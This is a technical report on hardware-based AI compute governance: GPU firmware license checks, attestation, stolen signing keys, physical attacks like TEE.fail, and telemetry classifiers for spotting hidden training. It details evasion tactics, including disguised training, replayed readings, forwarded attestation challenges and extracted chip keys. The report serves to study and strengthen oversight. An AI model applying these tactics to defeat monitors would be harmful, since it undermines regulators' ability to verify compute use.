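They state separately that an administrator in ordinary mode can freely modify the GPU's control and status registers, as well as its memory. This is a reason to worry about a firmware check in that mode, but it doesn't show that the host can change every register, including any NVIDIA might reserve for a check. In confidential-computing mode, the low figure for writable registers is encouraging, but even one could be enough to defeat the check if it controlled the meter.

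A meter that reused the GPU's existing performance counters would be a poor choice. Ansari considers it the cheapest approach but also the weakest against a determined operator, because the counters are accessible through firmware interfaces and were designed for debugging.

The operator can also interfere with messages between the driver and the GSP. In confidential-computing mode, the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of these messages, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the accompanying control data remained readable in shared memory. Someone who controlled the host could change some of this data to reorder, repeat or drop requests, but could not read or forge their contents.

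Petrie's offline license would still work if the operator replayed or dropped licenses, because the chip rejects a repeated license and a dropped one only makes the allowance run out sooner. A stop command from the regulator, however, would be useless if the operator could drop it.

The manufacturer's best defense is to let only verified firmware use the meter and halt controls, in every mode. NVIDIA can already hide most of this register window from the host with its BAR0 Decoupler, but it hasn't documented whether this firewall could protect a check in ordinary mode. Outside testers would also have to try writing to these registers, and NVIDIA would have to help them interpret the results.

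### Flaws in signed code and signature checks

Finding a security flaw in firmware can take a skilled team months. Once the team has written a working program that exploits the flaw, an operator can run the same program on every affected server.

The signature check itself may be flawed. On February 3, 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw in how its processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level code that controls how a CPU carries out instructions. Someone with administrator rights could load malicious microcode and break the protections of a confidential virtual machine. The attacker needed no special equipment and didn't have to open the server.

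Google's security researchers found a flaw in how AMD's Zen processors check microcode signatures. A digital signature normally covers a short hash of a file, so it must be practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. According to TechSpot, AMD computed the hash with AES-CMAC, which isn't suitable because its protection depends on a secret key. AMD had used an example key from a public standards document since its first Zen processors, so the researchers could create their own microcode that passed the signature check.

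Rizzo, Janke and colleagues (2025) report in *Entrysign* that the flaw affected every AMD CPU generation from Zen 1 through Zen 5. They had extracted the key from a Zen 1 processor through a separate flaw in its security processor. The key wasn't unique to that chip, so extracting it once helped them attack many others.

AMD could fix the flaw with an update. According to CyberInsider, Google reported it on September 25, 2024, and AMD had a fix by December 17. AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April 2025 and didn't expect to deliver the fix for one embedded processor until May.

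The new microcode helps stop attackers from loading malicious code, and a tenant can use the CPU's attestation report to confirm that the server has the update. So a cloud provider that wants customers has a reason to install it.

An operator under a license rule would have the opposite incentive. It would want to refuse the fix, because the flaw would let its GPUs run without a license. Attestation could reveal that a chip still had the vulnerable version, but it wouldn't stop the chip unless a license depended on the result. Even then, the regulator could only withhold future licenses, which wouldn't help if the flaw let the operator remove the license check.

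Genuine signed code can also contain flaws. A 2021 security bulletin covered several in the internal microcontroller of NVIDIA's GPUs. One, described in the vulnerability database CVE Find, could let a user with elevated privileges load vulnerable microcode and use it to reach protected information. Another, listed in the database Vulners, could let such a user corrupt program data. A third, also in Vulners, involves debugging functions with too little access control.

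These descriptions show that NVIDIA's microcontrollers have had flaws that someone with administrator access, which every operator has, could exploit. They don't establish that anyone could have removed a license check.

The databases rate some of these flaws as only medium severity, but those ratings are a poor guide for a regulator. A flaw usually scores lower if exploiting it requires administrator rights, because an administrator can already do a lot of damage. Under an export rule, the administrator may be the main person the check is meant to stop.

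A bad release remains dangerous after the manufacturer withdraws or replaces it, as NVIDIA's faulty mining driver showed. Suppose version 9 has a flaw and version 10 fixes it. A chip whose minimum version is still 8 will accept version 9, so an operator could install it to exploit the flaw. Petrie recommends testing every version thoroughly before releasing it.

Testing can't remove the risk entirely. If each release independently had a probability q of containing a flaw that defeats the check, the chance of at least one among k releases would be

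1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each firmware release independently has a 2% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 releases contains one. Raising the minimum version stops operators from loading older releases, but only on chips whose owners accept the change. A small, rarely updated piece of firmware would give operators fewer releases to search for flaws than the GSP's large resource manager does.

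### Stolen signing keys

An operator with the manufacturer's private signing key could remove the check, sign the altered firmware and install it on every chip that trusts the key, without needing to find a flaw in the firmware. Petrie notes that an insider could achieve the same result by signing a modified release or hiding a backdoor in an official one.

Different keys would give a thief different powers:

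| Stolen key | What the thief could do | What could limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's firmware-signing key | Sign firmware without the check | Revoking the key on each chip; looking for unfamiliar firmware in attestation reports |
| Regulator's license-signing key | Issue unlimited licenses | Requiring several signatures; using different keys for different batches of chips |
| One chip's attestation key | Sign false reports in that chip's name | Revoking that chip's certificate |

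Rollback protection doesn't help against a stolen firmware signing key, because the thief can give the altered firmware a higher version number than any official release. The manufacturer has to revoke the key instead. It also has to re-sign any good firmware that was signed with that key, or honest customers' chips will stop working. The operator who benefits from the theft will try to stop the revocation from reaching its own chips.

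Attestation may still detect the altered firmware, because its hash won't match NVIDIA's reference values even if the signature is valid. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU also derives the key that signs its attestation reports partly from measurements of its firmware. But an operator who doesn't need to pass attestation can keep computing.

Revoking one chip's identity is easier because it happens outside the chip. During attestation, the verifier asks an NVIDIA online service whether each certificate is still valid. If investigators discover that a chip's key was stolen, NVIDIA can revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers can reject later reports that rely on it without the owner's cooperation.

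A thief would need to steal two license keys if chips required signatures from two of three regulators, as Petrie suggests. If each key had a 5% chance of being stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least two being stolen would be about 0.7%. The risk could be much higher if the regulators all used the same equipment or contractor.

Petrie recommends storing the license keys for the later off-switch design in hardware security modules, which are built to use keys without revealing them. Using a different key for each batch of chips would also limit the damage from a stolen key. If a manufacturer divided its chips evenly into ten batches, a thief with one batch key could license only a tenth of them.

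### Physical attacks

The operator also has physical access to the machine, so it could attempt electrical attacks, circuit editing or tampering with the wires that carry a meter's signals. Gu and colleagues exclude the most sophisticated physical attacks from their threat model because modern GPU packages are dense and opening one could easily destroy it.

One simple defense in Petrie's 2024 design is for a chip with several clocks to compare them and cancel the rest of its license if their readings disagree. This makes tampering with one clock less useful, but it doesn't protect against someone who disables the comparison or the halt that follows. The design relies mainly on such attacks being difficult to repeat on thousands of chips.

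Research from 2025 on server CPUs gives reason to be careful about that assumption. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's CPU and one of its memory modules to observe the data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 using secondhand parts and simple soldering tools.

Intel's confidential-computing systems encrypt the same data in memory to the same pattern each time. By watching these patterns, researchers extracted a key that Intel's CPUs use in attestation. The server was fully updated, and Intel's system still classed it as trustworthy. With the key, the researchers could sign attestation reports for unprotected software.

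They also extracted signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. Two attacks disclosed a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, had targeted systems with the previous generation of memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

Patching doesn't solve this problem. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the memory encryption. According to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel and AMD consider the attack outside what their products promise to prevent, and AMD planned no firmware updates.

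Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine attestation report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. Applications accepted it, although the workloads ran without confidential computing. They had extracted keys from CPUs, not from the GPU.

Extracting a CPU key could defeat a check in a measured driver, because the CPU supplies the proof that the server runs the approved driver. With one extracted key, an operator might be able to sign false reports for many servers, so even an attack that requires a soldering iron could work at scale.

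A license check inside the GPU's firmware doesn't depend on the CPU's key, so the attack wouldn't turn an unlicensed GPU into a licensed one. The same equipment couldn't easily be used on an H100, because its main memory is inside the GPU package. But the fall in cost from $170,000 to under $1,000 shows how unreliable a cost estimate can be before someone seriously tries to build the equipment.

Some users of confidential computing have responded by accepting only CPUs they know are in secure locations. A regulator would have trouble doing the same, because the operator controls the building. Inspectors could approve particular machines, but they would also need a way to tell whether anyone had tampered with them between visits.

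### What current chips can withstand

Governance hardware doesn't have to prevent physical attacks if inspectors can detect them. Ansari argues that it should aim to provide strong evidence of tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than be completely tamper-proof. Cameras, surprise visits and seals on the servers could provide such evidence and, unlike a redesigned chip, can be used with hardware that operators already own.

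*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates firmware licenses on current chips "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", though it suggests that cameras and other tamper evidence might help. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the H100's rollback protection is secure enough.

Scher and Thiergart reached this judgment by considering states with physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on secretly evading an agreement. They want verification to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. A firmware license could fall far short of that standard and still stop a company with ordinary engineers.

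Nobody has tested a firmware license against either kind of attacker, so the judgment relies on public information about the chips. Scher and Thiergart write that existing chips don't appear to have undergone extremely rigorous testing. Petrie's more hopeful assessment is compatible with theirs because it also accepts that physical attacks could work, and mainly assumes they would be hard to repeat.

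*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about using AI chips to verify their own work. It predicts that, without a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips, these mechanisms will have design flaws that nobody can repair. One reason is that manufacturers compete on performance, and better security could delay the whole chip or make it slower. The paper therefore suggests separate hardware for verification, which engineers could design for security alone.

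### Thousands of checks in a new chip

Petrie's 2025 proposal would make the chip itself harder to attack. It assumes an opponent such as a secret billion-dollar project that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, so making an attack expensive may not be enough.

Disabling one of the chip's thousands of security blocks would leave the others in place. Petrie considers the likely attacks in turn:

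| Attack | Defense in the chip |
|---|---|
| Finding work that avoids the blocks | Auditors examine the layout to confirm that every computing and data route passes through several blocks |
| Causing errors with voltage changes or a laser | Blocks perform checks at random times, and detectors can cancel their allowance |
| Editing circuits with an ion beam | Security circuits sit beside essential ones, so an edit risks breaking the chip |
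| Extracting a secret | The main design stores only a public key, which can't sign licenses |
| Planting a backdoor during manufacture | Auditors take apart a sample of chips and compare them with the approved design |

A chip is harder to unlock when an attack must succeed on many separate blocks. If the chip needed all N blocks and the attack had an independent probability s of working on each, the chance of unlocking the whole chip would be sᴺ. With 10,000 blocks and a 99.9% success rate on each, that is about one in 22,000.

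Real attacks may not be independent, however. If the blocks were identical, an attacker could use a single design mistake to defeat them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in each chip. Some could use different signature algorithms, including ones meant to resist quantum computers, and others could avoid signatures by comparing parts of a long secret shared with the authorizer.

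Some blocks could also identify each license request with a permanent counter instead of a random number, whose quality is hard to verify. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 bits of memory that the block can write only once. This memory needs a high-voltage supply from outside the block, which an attacker might try to disable, so Petrie proposes the counter as an addition to the main design.

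Ansari points out that spreading the blocks out leaves them without a single protective barrier. The main alternative is to put one secure processor and the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe an enclosure that would respond to tampering by erasing secrets and permanently disabling the chip, perhaps by blowing many tiny fuses.

One enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets past the enclosure may have to defeat only one processor. The secure processor could also slow the AI chip, because it handles all the data going in and out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a later account of this design, acknowledges that early versions may have to accept weaker security and simpler rules.

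Neither design can protect the GPUs that operators already have. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. For the next five to eight years, many operators would therefore still have older chips that rely on firmware checks or have no check.

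## What each placement can observe

A firmware check that resists every attack described so far could still fail because it lacks information the rule depends on. The GPU has no reliable record of who is using it, where it is or what the date is. Programs on the host have access to much more of this information, but the operator can change those programs and most of the data they read.

In the table below, "direct" means that code in that placement can read the signal at its source, and "via host" means that other software on the host has to supply it. A signal is "easy to fake" if an administrator could change the reported value with ordinary software. It is "hard to fake" if changing the value would require a firmware flaw, a register that the host can write to, or physical tampering.

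| Signal | User-space agent | Kernel driver | GPU firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
| Firmware version | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
| Clock cycles | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
| Power | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
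| Utilization | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
| Memory use | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; hard to fake |
| Links to other GPUs | Via host; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct within the server; hard to fake |
| Process and user names | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Via host; easy to fake |
| Job labels | Direct; easy to fake | Not seen | Not seen |
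| Model code and data | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Direct, as raw memory contents; hard to fake |
| Network address | Direct; easy to fake | Via host; easy to fake | Via host; easy to fake |
| Wall-clock time | Direct; easy to fake | Direct; easy to fake | Via host; easy to fake |

The last column describes what a manufacturer could collect, but today's firmware doesn't record it for regulators. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use.

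Everything in both host columns is easy to fake because the operator controls every program between the GPU and the report. Monitoring tools usually get power, temperature and similar readings from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which runs on the host. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that an operator could invent these readings, or record them during a permitted job and replay them while a hidden one runs. If the chip signs its identity and firmware version, those two rows become hard to fake even when the host carries the report.

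Firmware could also inspect the model. A GPU has to hold code and data unencrypted in its memory while it works on them. Gu and colleagues recorded the GSP copying data out of protected memory at the driver's request 453 times during the life of one virtual machine. But few companies would want firmware to inspect their models, and it would need some way to determine what the weights were for, since they are just a long list of numbers.

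### Direct work submission

A training program sends the GPU a steady stream of commands, and passing each one through the operating system would slow it down. NVIDIA therefore lets the CUDA user-mode driver write to the GPU's hardware itself. The program needs the kernel driver at the beginning, to open a channel and to make a few of the GPU's registers available. NVIDIA's manual for those registers, which covers the Volta generation, gives four steps for submitting work:

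1. Write commands into a buffer.
2. Add an entry to the channel's queue that points to the buffer.
3. Update the marker that shows how far the queue extends.
4. Write the channel's number to a register, known as the doorbell, to announce the new work.

The GPU's hardware then fetches the commands and passes them to the compute cores or the engines that copy data. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) explains that the user-mode driver writes both the commands and the doorbell without entering the kernel. The GSP takes messages only from the kernel driver, so these commands don't go through the GSP either.

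Gu and colleagues reached the same conclusion after adding monitoring code to the kernel driver. They found that CUDA launched its programs and moved its data with "no visibility from the kernel space". Other companies' products work similarly. Microsoft's *User-mode work submission* describes a Windows feature that does not notify the kernel driver of each submission, and the Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes queues and doorbells for AMD GPUs.

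A modified kernel driver can still watch this route. A program can't reach the doorbell until the kernel driver has mapped it, so Yan and colleagues changed the driver to set a trap on the mapped address. Whenever the program rang the doorbell, the CPU paused the program. The driver then copied the new commands and forwarded the signal to the GPU. This produced a complete record of the commands the program had submitted.

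A manufacturer could put the same trap in a governance driver, but every submission would then have to wait for the kernel, a delay the direct route is designed to avoid. The record would also be hard to interpret. For example, one sequence that Yan and colleagues reconstructed copied 64 megabytes of data, which a program might do for almost any purpose. The operator could instead install a driver without the trap.

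Firmware can measure how hard a GPU is working without reading its commands. It could do this by reading the chip's own counters at intervals, which would be enough to enforce a quota on hours or clock cycles. Enforcing a rule that applies only to certain kinds of work would require more information.

### Management commands that reach the GSP

The GSP still receives the requests that set up and manage the work. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command. A CUDA program triggers some of them, mostly when it starts, when it opens channels and obtains encryption keys, and when it releases memory. Firmware could use these commands to record when a job began, how much memory it reserved and when it ended. During a three-week training run, it might have little to record between the first few minutes and the last few.

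The messages travel through shared memory on the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* describes one queue for commands and another for status messages. Even in confidential-computing mode, Gu and colleagues could read each message's header, which includes a sequence number and the number of queue slots the message fills. If a message filled more than one slot, they could infer its type with high accuracy.

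A hostile host would reorder, repeat or drop messages by changing the two pointers that mark the next message to read and the next free slot.

How much a dropped message would damage a usage record depends on whether the operator needs the GSP to act on it. Dropping a request to open a channel wouldn't hide a job, because the job couldn't run without the channel. But if the driver had to tell the GSP which customer was using the GPU, the operator would lose nothing by dropping that message.

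Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well. The host would then have more trouble picking out particular messages, though it could still block all of them.

### Location and time

The firmware has no network connection of its own. In a timed location check, the chip only signs a random number and doesn't receive the result. If a license depended on that result, the regulator would have to sign it and send it to the chip through the host.

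Measuring time poses a similar problem. A chip can count clock cycles only while it has power, so the count leaves out any time it spent switched off. NVIDIA's register manual describes a timer that gives the current time in nanoseconds since the start of 1970, with a resolution of 32 nanoseconds, but doesn't explain what sets it. If the host's driver sets the timer, the operator can choose the date.

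O'Gara and colleagues include real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that governance hardware might use. Without them, firmware could ask a trusted server for the time. The server's signature would prevent the operator from changing the answer, but the operator could still delay it. A message signed at noon would still have a valid signature if the host delivered it three days later.

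The chip can limit this trick by sending a fresh random number with each request. The server signs that number together with the time, T. If the reply arrives d seconds after the chip sent its request, the true time on arrival must be between

T and T + d

A reply that arrives 30 seconds after the request is at most 30 seconds out of date, and the firmware can reject any reply that takes too long. This relies on the chip measuring the delay correctly, so an operator who could slow the chip's clock might still get an outdated reply accepted.

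### Processes and job names

The kernel driver can identify the process that requests GPU memory, because the request goes through the operating system. A user-space agent can also query the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, for a job's name, the account that submitted it and the servers running it. The agent can combine this with host and network data, as NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence does with some of the readings it collects.

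For an auditor visiting an honest company, the scheduler's records may be the most useful evidence. They can show in one place that 128 servers worked on the same job. But the operator writes the job names, so a job called "protein-folding" could be training a language model. An account called "guest-17" also doesn't identify a customer.

Such records are still worth collecting because they can be checked against physical readings. If the scheduler lists a server as idle while the firmware in its GPUs reports full power, one of the two is wrong. To avoid a mismatch, the operator has to choose a label that fits the readings or make the readings match it.

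### Telling training from inference

Some proposed rules would restrict training but allow inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers. The two leave different physical traces. Both include a forward pass, which runs data through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference to process the same amount of text.

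Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a classifier could use these traces to recognize training. Once a second, they collected nine NVML readings: two measures of utilization, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. They made 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across all runs, including 421 disguised ones.

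In each of five rounds, the researchers also devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier. The disguises included mixing training with inference, slowing the clock, reserving memory in advance and imitating cryptocurrency mining. The first classifier, trained only on undisguised jobs, had a 0% detection rate against at least one disguise.

Later versions were much more accurate. When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier without one family of disguises and then tested it on that family, accuracy averaged 95.2%. The average fell to 92.2% when they included evaders who knew how the classifier worked. Against those evaders alone, accuracy ranged from 43% to 87%.

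One of these evaders ran its own copy of the classifier. It trained while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and switched to other work when the estimate rose. Tactics like this succeeded up to 94% of the time until the classifier was trained on examples of them. A regulator would therefore have good reason to keep the details of its current classifier secret.

Two other studies examined power use from outside the GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one H200 and took ten million readings a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole facility and looked for the rhythm of training steps.

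| Measurement | Result without disguise | Result with disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on one GPU | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other computing | At least 99% detection for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Simulated power of a facility | At least 96% of training runs detected, with a 1% false-alarm rate | One of eight disguises worked, hiding up to 73% of five-minute samples; over a full day, at least 87% of those runs were still detected |

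These methods don't depend on readings from the operator's software, but someone has to install and protect the meter. The probe also needs access to the individual server. A facility meter is much easier to guard, though it can't identify which GPUs did the training.

Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28–69%. The successful disguise in the facility study didn't slow the GPUs, but in small-scale tests it took 93–267% more computation to train a model equally well.

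Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect in both GPU studies. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adjusts a model by training a small number of added weights, and the evader hid short bursts of this training among long stretches of inference. This is a plausible way to modify an existing model in secret, but it would be a poor way to build a large new one.

Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training even when it was spread across several GPUs, probably because the GPUs have to exchange data in a recognizable pattern. However, their tests used no more than eight GPUs at a time, and training a frontier model may require thousands.

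False alarms would be a serious problem. The NVML classifier had a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If that rate applied to every 30-second sample, a GPU running only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day, and 1,024 such GPUs would trigger about 90,000. A regulator could wait until many samples agreed before acting. This would remove random errors, but not those caused by a legitimate job that resembled training.

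More detailed measurements may be impractical. Rahman and Tajdari compare their method with WAVE, an earlier system that reads 24 performance counters. WAVE distinguishes types of inference with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which is too much for a working cluster. Reading NVML once a second has no measurable effect on speed.

All the NVML results assume that the readings are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari say that using the classifier against someone who owns the hardware requires a protected way to read the counters, signed readings that the operator can't replay, and verified monitoring software. These requirements favor collecting the readings in firmware, which could sign the nine numbers and leave the regulator's computers to run the classifier.

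### How far to trust existing counters

The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links. Monfared and colleagues warn that an administrator on the host can reset, forge or suppress such counters. Their warning supports the low rating that Ansari's 2026 taxonomy of 20 governance mechanisms gives these counters against a determined operator.

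Ansari's ratings for related mechanisms show how much depends on the operator's attitude:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Recognizing AI training when the operator cooperates | Deployable now |
| Recognizing it when the operator resists | Needs more engineering |
| A meter on the chip that counts arithmetic | Needs research and development |

In April 2026, Ansari found no systematic test of disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari supplied one in June, so the second rating may now be a little cautious. Their work doesn't change the assessment of the counters, because they assumed the operator couldn't tamper with the counters. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and a separate processor in a sealed enclosure for international agreements.

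Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid trusting either the counters or the firmware. Their method has an outside computer send the GPU a puzzle with random inputs and time the answer. The puzzles include searching for a number with a particular hash, multiplying large matrices and doing calculations that must run in sequence. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer to answer. Another test checks whether data is really in the GPU's fast memory.

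The outside computer averages the answer time over many rounds and compares it with a limit. Random inputs stop the operator from preparing answers in advance, but a second GPU of the same model could presumably answer while the first one trained. The puzzles also use power and take time away from legitimate work. Monfared and colleagues present the results as rough indicators of use, not as proof of anything about a particular job.

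### A three-week training run

Suppose an operator trains a model on 1,024 GPUs, in 128 servers of eight, for 21 days. That is 504 hours on each GPU, or 516,096 GPU-hours in total. The three placements could produce very different records of it:

| Placement | What it could report | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| User-space agent | The job's name, the account, the dates and a list of 128 servers | One, from the scheduler |
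| Kernel driver | A process that held eight GPUs for 504 hours, and the memory it reserved | 128, one for each server |
| GPU firmware | A chip ID, about 3.1 × 10¹⁵ clock cycles, energy use and the volume of traffic over the GPU's links | 1,024, one for each GPU |

The user-space agent's record is the most complete but the least reliable. The firmware's records are much harder to forge, but each covers only one chip. If the GPUs used Petrie's offline licenses, which each allow 10¹⁵ cycles, every GPU would need four to finish the run. The regulator would have issued 4,096 licenses in total, so it would know how much use it had approved but not what the operator had trained.

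No single firmware record shows that the run involved 1,024 GPUs. In the servers that Gu and colleagues used, each H100 connects to four switch chips, which pass data to the other GPUs in the same server. Data for other servers leaves through network equipment that the host controls. A GPU could report how much data it sent across PCIe, but the host would have to report the destination.

A regulator could look for groups of GPUs that start, pause and stop together, since GPUs training the same model have to exchange results at regular intervals. The regulator would need records from all of them on a common timescale. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a more direct method for future chips, in which encrypted links between GPUs would help verify which ones belong to a cluster.

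The operator might also split the run among several cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold. If four providers each supplied 256 GPUs, each would record 129,024 GPU-hours. Somebody would need reliable customer names to match the four records and add them up to the full 516,096.

GPU-hours are also an imprecise measure of arithmetic. NVIDIA's figures for the A100, quoted in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), range from 19.5 trillion operations a second for 32-bit numbers to 624 trillion for 8-bit integers. The same number of clock cycles could represent 32 times as much arithmetic, depending on the number format. If these GPUs were A100s working with 16-bit numbers at 40% of their peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, the whole run would take about 2.3 × 10²³ operations, or about 2% of the 10²⁵ at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra obligations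 on a general-purpose model.

Power readings would give the regulator a second estimate, though perhaps an inaccurate one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* notes that NVML's documentation states an accuracy of ±5% only for two old GPU generations and gives no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter. If every GPU's reading were 5% too low, the error in this example would be about 25,800 GPU-hours, or 51 GPUs running for the full three weeks.

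A regulator may not need to identify every job if it can show that too little computing time was left for a prohibited one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms as much of it as possible, for example by running part of a declared job again on computers that both sides trust. If H is the total number of GPU-hours, V the number verified and R the number that the smallest prohibited run would need, the operator can't have carried out such a run if

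H − V < R

Suppose the operator says that the 516,096 GPU-hours were all inference, and the verifier confirms 450,000 of them. If a prohibited run needs at least 100,000, the remaining 66,096 aren't enough. But if the operator has another data center with 40,000 unverified GPU-hours, the two sites together have 106,096, which is enough for the run.

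## Host software that carries evidence signed by the GPU

The GPU can sign a statement that the operator can't forge, but it has no network connection of its own. In a split design, an ordinary program on the host carries the signed message to a remote server, which evaluates it. The operator controls the host, but nobody has to trust the program, because any change to the message would invalidate the signature. The program can still lose or delay the message.

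### Attestation step by step

Gu and colleagues reconstructed how an H100 produces such evidence in confidential-computing mode. The exchange with a verifier works like this:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses. When the GPU starts, it mixes this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key.
2. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificates and confirms that NVIDIA issued them and hasn't revoked them.
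3. The verifier sends a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before. The host passes it to the GPU.
4. The GPU produces a report with 64 measurements and the versions of its driver and firmware, and signs it with the attestation key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the report answers its own challenge.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions and compares them with the measurements. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

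A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The chain in the second step has five certificates. The GPU uses its device identity key to sign the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the device identity key, and further certificates link that one to NVIDIA's root certificate, which is self-signed.

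The last three certificates come from the driver on the host, so an operator could supply a false root and build a convincing chain under it. The verifier prevents this by discarding the root it receives and using its own copy. It does the same with the separate certificate chain for the reference values.

In the setup Gu and colleagues studied, the verifier runs inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine. That suits a tenant who wants to protect data, but a regulator needs a verifier outside the operator's control. NVIDIA runs one in the cloud, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it checks the evidence and issues a signed token with the result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the token's fields, which include an overall true-or-false result and the challenge. A regulator could therefore accept a token delivered by the operator if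 NVIDIA's signature is valid and the challenge is the one the regulator sent.

### Attestation in Fleet Intelligence

In Fleet Intelligence, the agent collects evidence from each GPU and sends it to the attestation service, which returns a pass or fail result for the dashboard. NVIDIA runs these checks daily or on demand. Documentation for an April version of the agent, pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), shows that each GPU's entry contains the evidence, a certificate, the challenge, and the versions of the driver and the card's firmware.

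Fleet Intelligence doesn't attest Hopper GPUs, even though the H100 can produce attestation reports in confidential-computing mode. According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, the agent's attestation applies to machines outside that mode. This helps governance because an operator can't avoid attestation on a Blackwell GPU just by leaving confidential computing off.

The operator can turn attestation off in the agent's settings. NVIDIA's *Configuration* describes one option that does this and another that sets the interval between attestations, which is 24 hours by default and can be as short as five minutes. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the agent sends a separate signal to show that it is running, so a server with attestation turned off could presumably still appear online. An auditor should check the date of each GPU's last successful attestation as well as the time of the server's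 last contact.

### What a valid report proves

Suppose the verifier sends a challenge and receives a valid report two seconds later. The report proves that within those two seconds, someone or something with a particular NVIDIA chip's key signed measurements that match approved firmware. If the key has never left the chip, the chip must have signed them.

The two-second limit works only if the verifier chooses the challenge. An operator who could choose the challenges might collect a year's worth of reports in an afternoon, ship the GPU abroad and submit one report a day.

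A valid report also doesn't show what firmware the GPU ran during the rest of the day. At the default interval, the operator could run different signed firmware for many hours between checks. Checks every five minutes would leave much less time for this, but they still wouldn't monitor the firmware continuously.

Three other things remain unproven:

- **The agent's other readings may be false.** They pass through the driver and two monitoring programs on the host, as NVIDIA's *Architecture* shows, and the GPU doesn't sign them.
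- **Other GPUs may not be reporting.** Each signature covers one chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests combining location checks with a central chip registry, which would give the verifier a list of chips to ask for.
- **The GPU may be somewhere else.** NVIDIA's attestation service collects the sender's IP address, but the agent can send its data through a proxy, a server that forwards traffic, so the address may belong to the proxy.

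Timing the reply sets an upper limit on how far away the GPU can be, although the host can still add delay. IAPS estimates that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

### Silence, selective answers and stolen keys

An operator who withholds reports doesn't have to defeat any cryptography. The verifier can ask again, and then someone has to investigate.

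An operator who submits evidence only for compliant chips, like the one who enrolled 9,000 GPUs out of 10,000, is harder to notice. To find the missing chips, the verifier can take chip IDs from the sales record and challenge each chip individually. A compliant GPU can't respond for a missing one, because its certificate identifies a different chip. The verifier then has a list of the chips that didn't respond, although those chips continue to work.

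The missing chip could still produce a valid report from another country. For example, a server in Malaysia could forward the challenge to a GPU in China and return the GPU's report. Chuang and colleagues similarly used a report from another computer's GPU. Timing the reply would reveal the forwarding if the verifier had a server close enough to the claimed location.

If the operator extracts a chip's key by physical attack, response times no longer show where the GPU is. A cheap computer at the approved site can hold the key and answer every challenge promptly while the GPU works elsewhere. It can also report whatever firmware the verifier expects.

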